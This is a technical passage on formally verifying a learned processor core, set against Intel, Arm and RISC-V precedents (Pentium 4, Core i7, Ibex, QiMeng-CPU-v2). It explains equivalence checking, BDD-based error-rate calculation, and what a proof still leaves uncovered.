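In the early 2000s, a circuit with 1,800 input bits would have been too large for a model checker to check in one piece. Schubert writes in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that Intel's model checkers could handle only some hundreds of inputs and registers, so engineers had to split each proof into many smaller ones. He expected SAT solvers to reduce or remove this need. Equivalence checkers already handled much larger designs because they compare the logic between matching registers one output at a time.

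However, those checkers rely on similarities between the circuits, and a learned graph probably has few internal parts in common with a human design. The team could have made the problem easier by splitting it by instruction. With the instruction fixed as `beq`, for example, large parts of both circuits have no effect and can be removed. About 50 instructions and 1,826 output bits give roughly 91,000 small comparisons (calculated for this reference), plus some for interrupts and invalid instructions. Many would be trivial, because most instructions leave most registers unchanged. Enlightenment-1 also has no multiplier, which would have been the hardest part to verify.

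The team could also have used BDD software to convert CPU-Man's logic into BDDs that test the input bits in the order the learning program selected. If the learned circuit is correct, the BDD for each output should be no larger than the corresponding part of the learned graph, which has only about a million nodes in total. Ordinary BDD software can store that many, although the graphs built during the conversion can be larger than the final ones. Where the learned graph uses different orders on different paths, the team could have compared it with the BDDs using the randomised equivalence test of Blum and colleagues.

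Nobody has published an attempt at either comparison, so it isn't certain that either would have finished. But the core is small and has no multiplier or pipeline, so at least most of its outputs could probably have been verified. The team could also have reported a partial result, such as a proof for all branch instructions.

### Calculating the error rate exactly

If the two circuits had differed, BDDs could have shown how much. An engineer builds a BDD for the joined circuit, which gives 1 for every input on which the processors disagree. The engineer then assigns each leaf its own value, 0 or 1, and works upward:

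share(node) = ½ · share(exit for 0) + ½ · share(exit for 1)

The value at the top is the exact share of possible inputs for which the circuits disagree. For the faulty `beq`, this would give the error rate, about 2.3 × 10^-13, without running any tests.

This share is the ε in the preprint's definition of the problem. Random tests can only put an upper limit on it. This calculation takes one pass through the graph and would show whether the circuit's accuracy was seven nines, thirteen nines or 100%. It counts every input equally, so it wouldn't give the error rate for real programs. But the BDD also contains every failing input, from which an engineer could see that `beq` was broken.

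### Proofs at Intel and Arm

The paper the team cites for its thirteen nines also describes a large programme of formal verification. Bentley reports that Intel had more than 10,000 proofs for the Pentium 4 by tape-out. The proofs exposed over 100 logic bugs, about 1.3% of the 7,855 that Intel recorded (calculated for this reference). Bentley believes about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One was the rare multiplication bug. In another, the floating-point adder signalled a carry that didn't exist, but only for a specific combination of numbers.

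Proving the whole Pentium 4 correct was far beyond the tools of the time. Intel concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier processors had gone on sale with bugs. Schubert gives slightly different totals, about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs. More than two years after the chip's launch, he reported that nobody had found a design error in the parts Intel had formally verified.

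Intel later replaced much of its testing with proof for one part of the Core i7, the execution cluster. This cluster carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple steps into which the processor breaks down its instructions. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe the work in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. Five to eight people worked on it at any time, about as many as Intel normally needed to test such a component, for a total of about 20 person-years. The team still ran basic tests early on but dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

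Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster. According to Kaivola and colleagues, one escaped because a specification was incomplete and allowed a wrong signal. Another was in logic that the team had not verified by tape-out. The third occurred because the cluster correctly followed a faulty protocol for working with the memory system.

Arm has also compared its processors with a formal model of their instruction set, in a project called ISA-Formal. Ploix and colleagues note that the project produced only bounded proofs and left out exceptions and the memory management unit, because Arm's processors are much more complex than a small RISC-V core. They add that bounded proofs can still be very effective at finding bugs.

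### The proof for Ibex

The closest precedent for Enlightenment-1 is Ibex, the small 32-bit RISC-V processor whose tests had reached over 90% coverage. Ploix and colleagues compared it with the Sail model. They also did so for CHERIoT-Ibex, a Microsoft version with extra memory protection. They proved that the processor always makes the same requests to memory as the model if both start in the same state. The argument has three main parts:

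- Every instruction changes the registers and memory exactly as the model requires.
- The state at the start of each instruction is the one that the previous instruction left behind.
- The processor always reaches its next instruction, provided that memory responds in time.

The Ibex proofs hold for any number of cycles. This required the researchers to find many facts that are always true inside the processor, mostly by studying proofs that had failed. Enlightenment-1 should need far fewer of these facts because it has no pipeline. But its learned circuit is a graph of about a million unnamed tests, without the named parts that help an engineer reason about Ibex.

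The work exposed around 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, which was still at an early stage, and two in the ordinary Ibex, even though it had been tested extensively. One of the Ibex bugs was practically harmless, but the other affected memory protection. If a program changed the protection settings with one particular type of instruction, the processor still checked the next instruction against the old settings.

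This proof also has gaps. It doesn't cover multiplication and division, debug mode or errors on the memory bus, and it assumes that memory responds within ten cycles. The researchers also switched off the optional bit-manipulation instructions, in which another group found a bug. Enlightenment-1 doesn't have the multiplication instructions, but it has atomic ones, which Ibex lacks.

Formal checks of small RISC-V processors have become fairly common. *A Methodology to Verify Functionality, Security and Trust for RISC-V Cores* reports several errors in how CV32E40P handles exceptions, which engineers found by comparing the processor with a formal model of the instruction set. Students in an MIT lab exercise use the verification tools Yosys and rIC3 to check a processor against a small part of the RISC-V definition for all possible inputs. Researchers also apply such checks to circuits designed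 by AI. *RealBench* (2025), a set of tasks for language models that write Verilog, includes a formal checker as well as tests that reach every line of code.

### The solver check in QiMeng-CPU-v2

The team did include a formal check in the design process for its next processor, the SMT solver check of the data predictor in QiMeng-CPU-v2. Cheng and colleagues require the following of the predictor for every state ψ and every set of stored values s:

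G_d(ψ, s) = F(ψ, s) or G_c(ψ, s) = 1

F gives the correct data and G_d the predicted data. G_c is 1 when the predictor makes no prediction. The solver can search for a violation of the rule, which is a case where the predictor supplies a wrong value.

A predictor that never made a prediction would pass this check, so the proof concerns only correctness. The team measured usefulness separately and found that the predictor covers about 70% of the dependent data.

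The check weakens the argument in the earlier footnote. A solver needs a formula for F, but Cheng and colleagues say they can observe F only through examples from a simulator. If they ran the check, they must have had another description of the correct behaviour, perhaps the Verilog of the single-cycle processor that the design starts from. With a similar description, they could have checked Enlightenment-1.

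The paper says only that the predictor "can be verified" in this way. It doesn't name the solver or give the size of the formulas or the running time. It also reports no proof for the whole processor, which the team instead tested on 10^12 instructions. If the initial single-cycle processor had an error, the finished processor could be wrong even if the predictor passed its check.

### What a proof leaves open

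The value of a proof depends on the specification it uses. Ploix and colleagues found a few cases in which the Sail model is stricter than the written RISC-V standard. After a breakpoint instruction, for example, the standard allows a certain register to hold either 0 or the program counter, while the model allows only the program counter. A correct processor could therefore fail the check. The researchers changed the model to allow for such cases and acknowledge that their proof applies to the modified version.

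The assumptions behind a proof can also be wrong. At Intel, Kaivola and colleagues turned every assumption about the rest of the chip into an automatic check and ran these checks during ordinary simulations of the whole processor, which led them to correct many of the assumptions. A proof for Enlightenment-1 would have needed similar assumptions about memory and interrupts.

The proof would have covered only the core, so an error in another part of the chip, such as the clock generator, could still stop the computer from working. If a separate circuit translates virtual addresses, it would have needed its own proof.

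Equivalence checking also does not measure the time signals take to pass through the gates. At 300 MHz, every signal has about 3.3 nanoseconds to settle before the registers store the next state. A circuit with correct logic will still store wrong values if its slowest path takes longer than that. Engineers check timing with separate software and by running the finished chip.

Even a processor with correct logic and timing can leak information. Ploix and colleagues describe another project, VeriCHERI, which found that an attacker could in principle learn something about protected data in CHERIoT-Ibex by measuring how long operations take. A proof that the processor computes the right results can't reveal this kind of flaw.

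Finally, a proof about logic does not rule out manufacturing defects or wear. Cheng and colleagues give Intel's Atom C2000 as their example of a costly processor error, but its fault was a clock circuit that wore out. Neither an equivalence check nor 10^13 tests on new chips would have revealed it. The Pentium's division bug would have been a better example, because the missing table entries were an error in the logic.
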